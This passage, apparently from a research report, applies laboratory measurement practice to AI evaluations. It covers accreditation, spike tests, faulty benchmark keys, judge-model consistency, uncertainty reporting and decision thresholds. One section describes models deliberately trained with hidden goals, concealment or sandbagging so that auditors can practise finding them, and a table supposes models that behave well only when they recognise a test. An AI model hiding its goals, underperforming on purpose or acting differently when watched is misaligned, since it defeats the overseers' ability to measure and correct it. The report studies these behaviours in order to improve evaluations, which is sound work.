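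It also doesn't show that any particular result is correct. FAPAS, which runs proficiency tests, says that compliance with ISO/IEC 17025 "alone cannot guarantee" accurate results and that only a proficiency test can confirm them. FAPAS has an obvious interest in that view, but the standard does require laboratories to take part in proficiency tests. FAPAS also stresses that taking part does not make a laboratory accredited.

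An AI evaluator working to ISO/IEC 17025 would have to validate its answer parser before relying on it, and that validation might have prevented Singapore's parsing fault. But accreditation would not show whether a test measures the trait its users care about.

### Whether anyone accredits AI evaluators

Singapore appears to have gone furthest toward accrediting AI testing firms. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority announced an accreditation scheme for them on 14 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes it as a programme for third-party firms, launched with a four-step guide to testing agents. The announcement is not yet evidence that any firm is competent. The scheme's value will depend on which tests it covers and whether firms must pass proficiency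 tests.

The European Union's AI Office is developing a system, distinct from accreditation, that would score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports that experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July. The AI Office wants evaluators to be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

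Other governments are at an earlier stage. A British government roadmap, as summarised by Wired-Gov, says the quality of AI assurance companies' services is unclear. The government plans to introduce a code of ethics and a skills framework first, then professional certification. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to accredit auditors and assign them to developers, funded by an opt-in industry fee. It argues that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on tests by companies or by vendors the companies selected. This overstates the case, because government institutes also test models, but letting developers choose their own auditors is a real weakness.

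Several accreditations in neighbouring fields are easy to mistake for accreditation of model evaluators:

- ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) concerns the inspection of robots and other physical systems, under ISO/IEC 17020. The lab serves companies that build with NVIDIA's own Halos platform.
- UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, has accredited the standards company BSI to certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate is about how an organisation manages AI, and does not report how any model behaves. BSI also sells tests of adapted language models, in a service called *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, but its accreditation for management systems does not extend to those tests.
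- Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* concerns the right standard but a much narrower technology.

### Adding a known amount and looking for it

Chemists often lack a reference material that resembles the food or blood they test. They can instead run a *spike-and-recovery* test, in which they measure a sample, add a known amount of the substance and measure again:

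$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{result after} - \text{result before}}{\text{amount added}}$$

If a chemist measures 2 micrograms of pesticide per kilogram in a spinach sample, adds 10 more, and then measures 9.5, the reading has risen by 7.5 of the 10 added, so the recovery is 75 per cent. A test like this could reveal the problem with the solvent described earlier, which always leaves a third of the pesticide behind.

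A recovery test might not reveal the whole loss. Pesticide that a chemist has just added sits on the surface and dissolves easily, while pesticide the plant absorbed as it grew may be harder to extract. Poor recovery is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but good recovery is weaker evidence that the method works on ordinary samples.

An AI evaluator can test a judge model by spiking a batch of transcripts with known failures. Suppose experts write 50 transcripts in which an agent leaks private data, and the evaluator mixes them into a batch before the judge grades it. If the judge flags 40 of the 50, its recovery is 80 per cent, with a standard uncertainty of 5.7 percentage points. The evaluator should also add transcripts that experts consider safe, because a judge that flags everything would have a recovery of 100 per cent.

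### Models with an implanted trait

Researchers can also spike the model itself by training it to have a hidden trait, such as a secret goal or a habit of underperforming on certain tests. They then ask evaluators who don't know the trait to find it. AI researchers call such a model a *model organism*, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

In detection studies from 2025 and 2026, auditors found many of the implanted traits, and they did best when they could search the model's training data. Auditors who could only talk to the model sometimes missed the trait. Tools for inspecting a model's internal activity helped in some studies and added little in others. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the trait and whether they had trained the model to deny it. Deliberate underperformance was particularly hard to detect, because a model that convincingly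 imitates a weaker one gives much the same answers as a model that really is weaker.

Implanted traits may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually implant a trait through brief training on one narrow subject, which can leave traces in the model's internal activity even when it is processing unrelated text. A natural trait would probably develop gradually, alongside everything else the model learns. An implanted trait also tends to be strong and consistent, and it is one the researchers could imagine. Auditors in these studies often know there is something to find, so they keep looking.

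Implanted traits could instead be harder to detect than natural ones, because some researchers train their models to conceal the trait, and a natural bad habit may not be concealed. Nobody has enough confirmed natural cases to measure the difference, so the commutability of implanted traits, as the term is used in laboratory medicine, is unknown.

The results are still useful, as chemical spikes are. An evaluator that can't find an implanted trait is unlikely to find a subtler natural one, but success with implanted traits doesn't justify quoting the same detection rate for natural ones. The tests also use few models, so the measured rates are uncertain. If an evaluator detects the trait in 8 of 10 spiked models, the 95 per cent interval for its detection rate runs from 44 to 97 per cent. If it raises no false alarms on 10 ordinary models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31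 per cent.

Chemists also report the smallest amount a method can reliably detect. Evaluators could do the same by training several models to show a trait at different frequencies and reporting the lowest frequency their evaluation reliably detects. Even with a perfect grader, an evaluator needs 59 relevant trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once if it occurs in 5 per cent of them, and 299 if it occurs in 1 per cent.

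### Wrong keys and faulty tests

All these checks require knowing the right answer. The answer keys or test programs that come with benchmarks are supposed to supply it, but they are often wrong.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software bugs, was meant to be a clean benchmark. Three experts had reviewed each candidate problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138:

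| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation and reject other correct solutions | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the problem description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A programmer who fixes the bug but gives the function a different name fails the tests.

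OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4 per cent is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. If no model could pass those 82 and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, only three points above the best published score at the time, 80.9.

Some models still pass the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, it correctly recalled when a software project had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not. A model that passes such a test has probably seen the answer in training, so evaluators might keep a few of these tests to check for contamination.

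The audit also looked for only one kind of fault. Checking the problems that o3 failed will uncover tests that reject correct solutions, but tests that accept wrong solutions are mostly among the problems it passed. Correcting only the first kind of fault would raise scores, for the same reason that debugging only surprising scores does. An auditor should therefore include a random sample of the problems that models pass.

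### Why a majority of models cannot replace the key

One easy way to look for wrong answer keys is to find questions on which most models disagree with the key. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions this way in their audit of cybersecurity benchmarks. An automated checker that searched for evidence online then examined 998 of them. It confirmed that the key was wrong for 238 (23.8 per cent), judged 653 to be false alarms, and left 107 unresolved.

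If the team had replaced the key with the majority's answer on all 998 questions, it would have corrected at most 238 keys and made 653 correct ones wrong. Disagreement among models is a good way to choose which keys to check first, but somebody still has to check them. It also can't reveal a wrong key that most models agree with, perhaps because they learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

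### Judges that change their verdicts

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested how consistent a judge model is on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts. Yorke ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge three times on the same answers, with the same instructions and dated version and the temperature at zero.

Across three runs, the overall score barely changed, at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. But the outcome for individual prompts, such as a win or a tie, changed between any two runs 21.2 per cent of the time on average. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the changes largely cancelled out. Most of the changes were close calls. When the judge had rated the two answers as equal, a rerun changed the outcome 43 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent when it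 had a strong preference.

Yorke also varied the judge's instructions:

| Instructions to the judge | Outcomes that change on a rerun | Outcomes that differ from the default | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.2% | | |
| Put accuracy first | 19.3% | 26.9% | −0.5 |
| Give only the verdict, without reasoning | 5.6% | 41.6% | −4.1 |
| Put accuracy first and give only the verdict | 2.0% | 46.6% | −4.0 |

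The most repeatable set-ups were not necessarily the best, since a judge that called every comparison a tie would be perfectly repeatable but useless. When the judge gave only its verdict, it called a tie on 43.5 per cent of prompts instead of 18.5 per cent.

Switching to a different judge model changed more verdicts than rerunning the same one. Yorke measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.76 between reruns of GPT-4.1, but 0.55 between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.44 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

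These judges may be good enough to compare two models across 500 prompts. They are much less suitable for deciding whether a single response is dangerous, because the verdict may change on the next run. Even a ranking can change between runs when scores are close. The three identical runs placed the tested model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

### Judges against human annotators

Consistency doesn't show whether a judge is right. In the joint exercise on fraud and data leaks, Seah and colleagues compared two judge models with human annotators on whether an agent had behaved safely. One judge disagreed with the humans on about 23 per cent of tasks on average (15 to 36 per cent, depending on the language), and the other on about 28 per cent (23 to 41 per cent). Seah and colleagues concluded that judge models could not yet reliably replace people for this work.

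The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, although both judges were stricter on the Mandarin transcripts. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In others, the agent began a harmful task, then paused to ask a question. Humans counted that as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed it because the agent had not finished. One judge recognised that an agent had started the task but still classed the response as an outright refusal.

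Stronger judge models have come out since, so today's rates may be lower. But a stronger model wouldn't necessarily resolve the disagreement about partial compliance. That depends on what the evaluator means by "safe", which the evaluator has to define in the instructions.

If the human labels are right, an evaluator can use them to correct a judge's total. Let $q$ be the share of all transcripts that the judge flags as unsafe, $s$ the share of truly unsafe ones that it flags and $f$ the share of safe ones that it flags by mistake. The true unsafe share is then

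$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a judge flags 20 per cent of transcripts, and a human-labelled sample shows that it catches 70 per cent of unsafe transcripts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. The corrected share of unsafe transcripts is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 23 per cent. But the annotators in the joint exercise sometimes disagreed about the same transcript, so their labels are not a perfect reference either.

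### Estimating accuracy without a key

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when no test for a disease is certain. They use *latent-class models*, which treat the patient's true condition as hidden and infer each test's accuracy from the pattern of agreement between tests. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model of this kind for several clinicians who assess the same patients. Applied to judge models, the usual calculation goes as follows:

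1. Take the majority verdict on each transcript as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with that guess.
3. Recalculate the probability that each transcript is unsafe, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

A simplified version needs only a calculator. Suppose each judge is equally likely to make a mistake on safe and unsafe transcripts, and judge $i$ is right with probability $a_i$. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, it follows that

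$$2 \times \text{agreement}_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Call the left-hand side $c_{ij}$. With three judges there are three such equations, and solving them for judge 1 gives

$$2a_1 - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\, c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

Suppose judges A and B agree on 78 per cent of transcripts, A and C on 74 per cent, and B and C on 71 per cent. The values of $c$ are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. For A, the square root is 0.8, so A is right 90 per cent of the time. The same formula gives 85 per cent for B and 80 per cent for C. The calculation uses no correct answers, but it needs one extra assumption, that the judges do better than chance, because accuracies of 10, 15 and 20 per cent would produce the same agreement.

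In 1980 Hui and Walter showed how to estimate error rates with only two tests, by giving both to two groups of patients with different rates of the disease. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results, so each group provides three independent proportions, or six in total. There are also six unknowns: the share of sick patients in each group, and each test's detection rate and false-alarm rate. One group would provide only three proportions for five unknowns.

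The joint exercise had data in the form the Hui–Walter method uses, with two judges and two agents, and one agent behaved safely about twice as often as the other. But the method assumes that each judge's accuracy is the same for both groups. That assumption would be hard to defend if the groups were different languages, since the judges disagreed with humans most on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. It is also doubtful for the two agents if they fail in different ways.

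### How shared errors mislead the model

Latent-class models also assume that graders make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely for judge models that come from the same developer or learned from similar data. Suppose A, B and C are all right 80 per cent of the time, but A and B are related models. C's errors are independent of theirs. The simplified formula gives these estimates of accuracy:

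| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if A and B share three-quarters of their errors | Estimate if A and B share all their errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 70% | 68% |

The model treats agreement between A and B as evidence that both are right. It rates C lower for disagreeing with them, although C is just as accurate and is the only judge that can reveal their shared mistakes. Because the model has three equations and three unknowns, it fits the data perfectly, and the output doesn't show that anything is wrong.

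An evaluator who treated three reruns of one judge as three graders would have the same problem. Reruns of GPT-4.1 agree with one another more than different judges do, and the statistical model would count that consistency as accuracy.

A fourth judge, D, can expose some shared errors. If all four judges err independently, $c_{AB} \times c_{CD}$ should equal $c_{AC} \times c_{BD}$. If D is also right 80 per cent of the time and independent of the others, but A and B share three-quarters of their errors, the two products are 0.29 and 0.13 respectively. Medical statisticians can then add terms to the model for errors that A and B share, though each extra term needs more data.

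Adding more judges does not help if they all make the same mistake. Suppose every judge tends to pass agents that partly comply with a harmful request, and this makes their common view wrong on 10 per cent of transcripts. Each judge also disagrees with that common view at random 10 per cent of the time. The two products match, and the model estimates each judge's accuracy at 90 per cent when it is actually 82 per cent.

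The joint exercise found leniency of this sort in most languages, so evaluators who use a latent-class model of judge models also need some labels from outside the group of judges. For a judge that is 80 per cent accurate, expert marks on 200 randomly chosen transcripts would give an accuracy estimate with a standard uncertainty of 2.8 percentage points, which is precise enough to rule out the 95 per cent that the latent-class model gave to A and B.

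## Reporting a result and deciding on it

The people who act on an evaluation often see only its final score, which they can easily misread. In an invented example, a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 65 per cent on a set of network-attack tasks. Eight evaluators test its new model and get scores of 59.8, 61.3, 62.3, 63.2, 64.2, 65.2, 66.4 and 68.0. Each states a standard uncertainty of 1.0 point. The consensus value of 63.8 is below the 65 per cent threshold, but three of the eight scores are above it.

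### What the report should state

A report on this comparison needs at least the following entries:

| Entry | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Percentage of 400 named tasks solved in one attempt, with a fixed prompt, scaffold and token limit |
| Value | 63.8 |
| Interval and its meaning | 61.5 to 66.1, a 95 per cent interval for the consensus value |
| Uncertainty budget | *u* = 1.0 for each evaluator, covering repeated runs and grading but not the choice of tasks, which everyone shared |
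| Evaluators | Eight, each with its own harness, none paid by the developer |
| Dark uncertainty | τ = 2.5 points (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 5.4) |
| Exclusions | One run, because its tool server failed; the evaluator repeated it in full |
| Reference | The evaluators' own consensus, with no outside check |

Without the third entry, a reader can't interpret a "±". It might mean one standard uncertainty or two, and it might cover only the variation between runs.

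The number of evaluators can also mislead if they are not independent. Costa audited 71 quantitative results on AI progress and found that 52 came from one programme, METR's time horizon. Costa then squared each source's share of the results, added the squares and divided one by the total. This gave 1.85, so the 71 results are about as diverse as results from two equally represented sources. The same calculation gives 1.7 judge models for the earlier example of ten evaluators, where seven use one judge model and three use another.

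### NIST AI 800-2 and current practice

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is the closest thing to official American guidance on such reports. NIST released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. That draft still seems to be the current version in early December. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST invites comments on a newer draft, but that one covers tests of how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

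AI 800-2 is voluntary and mainly addresses technical staff at organisations that run evaluations. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the guidance recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and avoiding claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested. The guidance also suggests that staff consider reporting item-level results, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

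These recommendations cover the first few entries in the table well. The draft names two sources of variation, the randomness of the model's outputs and the choice of test items, and warns that a statistical analysis may miss the effects of prompt format and the test environment. Part of τ comes from such effects. An organisation working alone can't estimate τ, but it could at least write "one evaluator, τ unknown".

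In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to go further and have reports include the variation between runs on each task. Two agents can both score 70 per cent on 100 tasks even if one always fails the same 30 and the other fails a different 30 each time. A user can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second. The researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task, and found that accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only marginally.

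UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the international network of government AI institutes calls uncertainty estimates critical and recommends describing each evaluation separately. Its members did not agree on how flexible a report template should be. A template with a short compulsory core seems best, because readers will notice a blank next to "exclusions" more easily than a missing paragraph. The network also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility.

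Developers disclose many of their evaluation settings, but the settings change between releases. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic averaged the scores from 5 runs for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, and 5 for Opus 4.7. Google averaged 10 runs for Gemini 3. OpenAI averaged 4 runs for o3-mini, on 477 of the 500 tasks.

Some of these differences matter much more than others. If the model succeeds half the time on a quarter of the tasks and is consistent on the rest, going from 5 runs to 25 reduces the standard uncertainty of benchmark accuracy from 0.5 points to 0.2 but does not change the expected score. Turning on reasoning, however, changes the measurand. If a report lists both changes in the same footnote and gives no interval, readers have to work out which one matters more.

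### Predicting the next evaluator's score

The interval of 61.5 to 66.1 describes where the consensus value probably lies. People often read such an interval as the range in which another evaluator's score would fall, but that range is much wider. For $N$ evaluators with equal stated uncertainties $u$, the two intervals are

$$\text{consensus:}\quad \bar{x} \pm t\,u(\bar{x}), \qquad u(\bar{x}) = \sqrt{\frac{u^2+\tau^2}{N}}$$

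$$\text{new evaluator:}\quad \bar{x} \pm t\sqrt{u^2(\bar{x}) + \tau^2 + u_{\text{new}}^2}$$

The *prediction interval*, on the second line, adds the new evaluator's own effect and its stated uncertainty. The multiplier $t$, from Student's t-distribution, is 2.36 for eight evaluators and 95 per cent confidence.

In the invented case, $u(\bar{x})$ is √(7.25/8), or 0.95 points, and the consensus interval is 63.8 ± 2.3. For a new evaluator with $u_{\text{new}}$ = 1.0, the standard uncertainty of the prediction is √(0.91 + 6.25 + 1), or 2.86 points, so the prediction interval is 63.8 ± 6.8, or 57.0 to 70.6.

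A score of 69 from a ninth evaluator would therefore be no reason for alarm, although it is well outside the consensus interval. Adding evaluators shrinks the width of the consensus interval towards zero, but the prediction interval never gets much narrower than ±5.3 points unless somebody finds the causes of the disagreement.

### Guard bands

A limit of 65 needs a decision rule for cases such as a score of 64.9 with an uncertainty of 2. JCGM 106, a guide to conformity assessment, describes the options. Under *simple acceptance*, anything measured at or below the limit passes, so an object measured exactly at the limit has about an even chance of having a true value above it.

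Under *guarded acceptance*, the measured value has to be below the limit by a safety margin called a *guard band*. If $L$ is the limit, the highest value that passes is

$$A = L - t\,u(\bar{x})$$

Here $t$ is one-sided because only a value above the limit matters. For 95 per cent confidence, $t$ is 1.645 when the uncertainty is well known and 1.895 when the uncertainty is estimated from the spread of eight results.

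| Calculation | Standard uncertainty | Guard band | Highest score that passes | Does 63.8 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring τ | 0.35 | 0.6 | 64.4 | Yes |
| Including τ, as if exactly known | 0.95 | 1.6 | 63.4 | No |
| Including τ, estimated from eight scores | 0.95 | 1.8 | 63.2 | No |

Including τ reverses the decision. With no other evidence about the model, the chance that its true score is above 65 is about 0.03 per cent without τ and about 12 per cent with it. Software faults mostly lower scores, so the consensus may also be too low, which is the unsafe error when testing for a dangerous capability.

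Most real decisions rest on one evaluator. Suppose one of these eight tests the developer's next model alone. It would pass any score up to 63.4 if it relied on its stated uncertainty of 1.0. But if τ is still 2.5, the uncertainty of its result is 2.7 points, and the highest score it should pass is 59.9. It can't detect the extra uncertainty from its own data, which is a good reason to hold comparisons before a limit comes into force.

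### Reporting failures that nobody observed

Many safety evaluations look for behaviour so rare that the usual result is zero. The binomial formula then gives a standard uncertainty of zero, which is absurd. The report should instead give an upper limit, the highest failure rate $p$ at which $n$ trials would still produce no failures 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

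By the *rule of three*, if no failures occur in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be about 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. "Not observed" means little without the upper limit, because the same words could describe 30 trials or 300,000.

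The rule assumes that the trials are independent, the grader misses nothing and the model behaves as it would in real use. When one of these assumptions fails, the limit rises:

| 300 trials, no failures recorded | Upper 95 per cent limit |
|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 1.0% |
| The grader catches only 80 per cent of failures | 1.2% |
| The model recognises 80 per cent of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those | 5.0% |
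| The trials are 30 scenarios run ten times each, and each scenario always gives the same result | 9.5% |

The last row is a trap for anyone who reruns a small set of scenarios, because the 300 runs amount to only 30 trials.

An instrument can give a small reading even for a blank sample, so chemists limit false alarms by setting a *critical value*, a reading that a blank would seldom exceed. They then work out the *detection limit*, the smallest true amount that would usually produce a reading above the critical value.

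Suppose a judge model wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe transcripts. In 300 safe transcripts it would flag about three. False alarms alone would produce seven or more flags only about 3 per cent of the time, so an evaluator could reasonably treat seven as evidence of a real problem. But for a 95 per cent chance of getting seven flags, the tested model has to fail in about 3 per cent of trials, even if the judge catches every failure. An evaluation with this judge can easily miss a failure rate of 2 per cent. Having people read every flagged transcript would take very little work, and it would remove the false alarms and lower the detection limit from about 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

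None of these figures measures how severe a failure is. Returning results in the wrong format and deleting a company's database both count simply as failures. The Princeton group asks for the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity to be reported alongside the average, which is sensible for any agent that can act without approval.

### Who has to prove what

Some people who worry about AI risk may not welcome wide intervals, because a developer can use them to dismiss a warning. Suppose a model fails in 2 of 300 trials. The 95 per cent interval for its failure rate runs from 0.08 to 2.4 per cent. The developer can truthfully say that the real rate may be below 1 in 1,000, but a critic can use the same interval to show that it may be above 2 per cent.

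The worry is justified wherever a regulator has to prove danger before acting. Under that rule, which JCGM 106 calls *guarded rejection*, an object fails only if its measured value exceeds the limit by more than the guard band. In the invented case, the consensus would have to exceed 66.8 before the developer had to add safeguards. At 63.8, neither the developer nor the regulator can show which side of the limit the model is on, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

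It also decides who gains from poor measurement. The table keeps the spread of the invented scores and changes only the number of evaluators.

| Evaluators | Highest score that passes if the developer must prove safety | Highest score that passes if the regulator must prove danger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.5 | 69.5 |
| 8 | 63.2 | 66.8 |
| 20 | 64.0 | 66.0 |

If the developer has to prove safety, it has a reason to pay for more evaluators and to help them find out why they disagree. With twenty evaluators, a consensus of 63.8 would just pass. If the regulator has to prove danger, the developer does best with a few evaluators who disagree.

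Reporting a narrower interval would not solve the problem. In the invented case, the developer is cleared only if the calculation ignores τ. Understating the uncertainty strengthens a warning only when the score is on the dangerous side of the limit, and a developer can discredit that warning as soon as another evaluator gets a different score.

Putting the burden on developers has a real cost. With eight evaluators, a model whose true score is 63, two points under the limit, would fail about four times in ten. Small developers may be unable to pay for twenty evaluations. Whether the cost is worth bearing depends on how bad each mistake would be. If $P$ is the chance that the model is over the limit, holding it back is the better choice when

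$$\frac{\text{cost of wrongly passing it}}{\text{cost of wrongly holding it back}} > \frac{1-P}{P}$$

A 95 per cent guard band on the developer's side holds a model back whenever $P$, the probability that a pass would be wrong, is above 5 per cent. This implies that a wrong pass is 19 times as bad as a wrong delay. Simple acceptance implies that the two are equally bad. Guarded rejection implies that a wrong delay is 19 times as bad as a wrong pass, which is hard to defend for a model that might help people attack computer networks. In the invented case, $P$ is 12 per cent, so holding the model back is the better choice if a wrong pass is more than about 7 times as bad as a wrong delay.

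A fixed 95 per cent threshold therefore reflects a judgement about the consequences of error, and the right threshold depends on the decision. A developer can easily reverse a decision to test for another week, but can't recall a model after publishing its weights. The decision rule could also cover results between the two guard bands, for example by requiring temporary safeguards until four more evaluators have reported. Like the method for combining scores, the rule should be fixed before anyone takes measurements.

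The decision rule also needs to be public. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the US government announced in August that it had finished a framework for testing advanced models, but didn't disclose the document or its metrics. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework sets any limits, or whether a score of 63.8 against a limit of 65 would pass.
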